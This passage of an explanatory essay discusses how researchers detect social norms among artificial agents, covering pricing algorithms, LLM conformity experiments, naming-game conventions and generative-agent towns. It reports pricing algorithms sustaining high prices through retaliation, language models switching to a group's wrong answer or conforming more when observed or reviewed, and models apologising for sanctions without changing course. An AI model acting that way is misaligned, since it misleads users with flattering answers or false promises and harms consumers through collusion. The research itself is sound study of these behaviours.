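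An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose each firm earns 6 per round at the high price and δ is 0.95. Keeping the price high is then worth 6 / (1 − 0.95) = 120. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 9 in that round. If the rival ignores the price cut and profits return to 6, the cut is worth 123, so it pays. If the cut leads to a five-round price war with a profit of 3 in each round, it is worth only about 110.

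High prices alone would not be evidence of such punishment. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, algorithms restricted output, which raises prices, even when they had no memory and so could not punish a rival's past behaviour. The restriction was larger without memory. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those algorithms had merely failed to learn the best strategy. Comparing algorithms with and without memory serves much the same purpose as the removal test.

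Anagnou and Salge contrast Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms with the traders because the algorithms settled on different prices in different sessions under identical conditions. One could also distinguish the two cases by what each participant would gain if the others broke the pattern. A trading firm profits when its rivals are slow, whereas a pricing algorithm earns less when its rival cuts the price, and it retaliates with cuts of its own. This retaliation is at least something like a demand to keep prices up, while no trading firm demands speed of the others.

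### Conformity without a community

Anagnou and Salge also apply their definition to two experiments with language models. In one, Zhu and colleagues adapted Asch's conformity experiments. They gave the model a question that it could answer correctly by itself, but the prompt listed the same wrong answer from several other participants. The model often switched to the wrong answer.

The model's behaviour shifted towards the group's, although the other participants were only lines of text that could not react to the model, reward it or punish it. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the model reproduced a pattern that people had maintained in the communities whose writing it learned from. They call this an emulated regularity.

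They also think the model has an emulated stake, meaning that training has left it acting as if agreement mattered. An experiment by Bito and colleagues supports this. Models voted in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer. They conformed more when the ballot was named than when it was secret, and more when the vote would count in a performance review. Five of the six models showed this kind of conformity. If such models worked in a real group whose members could reward or punish disagreement, this tendency could become the basis of a norm.

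### Twenty-four agents choose a letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) reports the other experiment, which used the naming game, a standard model of how conventions arise. In each interaction, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five interactions. It was told to maximise its points, but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

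Groups of agents came to agree on a single letter with each of the four models tested. Groups using three of the models agreed by round 15, while those using Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won more often than others, even for models that showed no preference in their first choice. A version with only the letters Q and M shows how this can happen. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time at first, which was not significantly different from half, but 56.3% of the time by their third interaction. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, returned to M 85% of the time, whereas one that had failed with Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Such asymmetries add up as agents meet others who already favour M.

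Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to convert the rest. The 2% figure comes from groups of 48, where it means a single agent.

The shared letter is a norm by Anagnou and Salge's definition because the agents affect each other's scores and different groups can settle on different letters. It is only weakly a norm, though, because some letters are favoured. The experimenters also created the stake themselves by attaching points to a match, so the result doesn't show which norms models would form from stakes of their own.

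The agents' convention is hardly a norm by Malle and colleagues' definition, because no agent demands anything of another. The penalty for a mismatch comes from the rules of the game and falls equally on both players. After a mismatch in its first interaction, a Llama 3.1 agent switched letters in the next one 97% of the time, whereas a queue would soon break down if people responded to someone pushing in by doing the same.

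"Convention" fits better, since any letter would work and each agent keeps using one because its partners use it. But Lewis's definition requires people to expect the rest of the population to conform, and these agents had no information that a population existed.

### Whether training supplied the convention

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) suggest that the models may have reproduced material about such games from their training data. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move, and many predicted that the players would converge.

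Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models had misunderstood the situation. When asked, every model they tested described a game against one opponent. If agents had always repeated the first letter that succeeded, as the models' answers recommended, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the group would never have agreed. A memorised outcome also doesn't explain how a minority could overturn an agreement, or why groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes switched from one letter to another without any minority.

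The reply makes it unlikely that the models were reproducing a remembered result. But they could have learned a strategy from their training text, such as repeating what has recently worked and switching after a failure. Agents with that strategy could reach agreement and also give in to a stubborn minority. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that a model might infer part of this strategy from prior knowledge, and don't see it as a problem. So the agents may well have learned how to play from training, while each group's history largely determined which letter it settled on.

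In other cases, training determined the outcome as well. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, their groups systematically agreed on A, which individual agents already overwhelmingly preferred.

Group size can affect which convention a group adopts, too. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied eleven pairs of words with four models in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. To simulate very large groups, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, and gave simulated agents those probabilities. In small groups, early luck could decide which word won. In larger groups luck averaged out, and above a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

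Above that size the convention fails the rerun test, and Anagnou and Salge reclassify it as social scaffolding. The result is strange if we are asking what the agents have learned, because each agent has the same probabilities and faces the same penalties whatever the group's size.

Larger groups may not always be more predictable in this way. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how agents' opinions depended on the majority's opinion in groups of 20 to 500. As the groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly, while the agents' built-in bias tended to matter less.

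### What the rerun test leaves out

Another problem with the rerun test is that it may exclude prohibitions on killing. Probably every human community forbids its members to kill each other at will. If communities always end up with some such prohibition, it fails the test, however fiercely people enforce it. Westra and colleagues, whose own definition doesn't require norms to pass this test, want any basic concept of a social norm to include prohibitions on theft and violence. Anagnou and Salge could reply that communities differ in exactly what they forbid, but then only those details would count as norms, and not the prohibition that all the communities share.

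The taboo on pink berries fails for a similar reason. The designers decided which berries the agents would profit from punishing each other for eating. The planting groups in Vinitsky and colleagues' study do better, because some settled on a colour that none of their members preferred.

Researchers can't restart a human society, but they can compare similar societies. Anagnou and Salge cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, where nearly everyone in a village divided harvests between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall. Comparisons can also uncover a prohibition that nobody breaks. If left-handed writing is common in one community and almost unknown in an otherwise similar one, Westra and Andrews would suspect a prohibition in the second, even if they never saw anyone punished.

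### Norms without norm-followers

Critics find the behavioural definition too broad. Westra and Andrews discuss Mormon crickets, which march in swarms of millions when they run out of protein and salt. Each cricket chases the one in front to eat it and flees from the one behind. Because other members of the swarm harm stragglers by eating them, the march counts as a normative regularity under this definition.

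Westra and Andrews accept this consequence. They reply that some human norms may work similarly. For example, someone could learn to walk on an escalator because people who stand still get jostled, without representing any rule. They add that researchers who want a narrower concept can restrict it without referring to minds, for example to patterns that persist after enforcement stops, or to cases where the members also enforce the enforcement.

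The other main objection is that the tests don't reveal what any member has learned. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms are the clearest case, because each contains only a table of values, the kind of agent the 2019 argument describes. Together they sustain a pattern that Anagnou and Salge say has the marks of a norm, but neither could tell a new competitor that price cuts are forbidden. Anagnou and Salge reply that they deliberately leave this question for a second step. Once researchers have detected a norm, they can investigate what is at stake for the agents and whether it comes from the prompt, fine-tuning or earlier training.

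That division of labour is reasonable for a researcher but of little use to a newcomer. A robot on the beach can't stop people scolding for a day or restart the community to see whether they form a different queue. It has to infer the norm from inside a single group, and then it matters what it stores.

Designers can make agents' norms visible by building explicit representations of them into the agents. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) gave each language-model agent in a simulated town a database of personal norms. Each entry contains the norm in words, a score for its importance and a label for whether it describes what people do or what they ought to do. A few agents campaigned for their norms, and in every run all the agents came to accept and follow some of these norms. One habitual smoker adopted "no smoking indoors" and later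 reminded another agent of it.

In these experiments, researchers can read what each member has learned, including whether it distinguishes common behaviour from required behaviour. Anagnou and Salge object that such experiments study the norms and mechanisms that designers put in, not what groups of language models would produce by themselves. They also warn that a language model may apologise when sanctioned and promise to change, then carry on as before. A database entry could also have no effect on behaviour, so researchers would still have to check whether the smoker goes outside.
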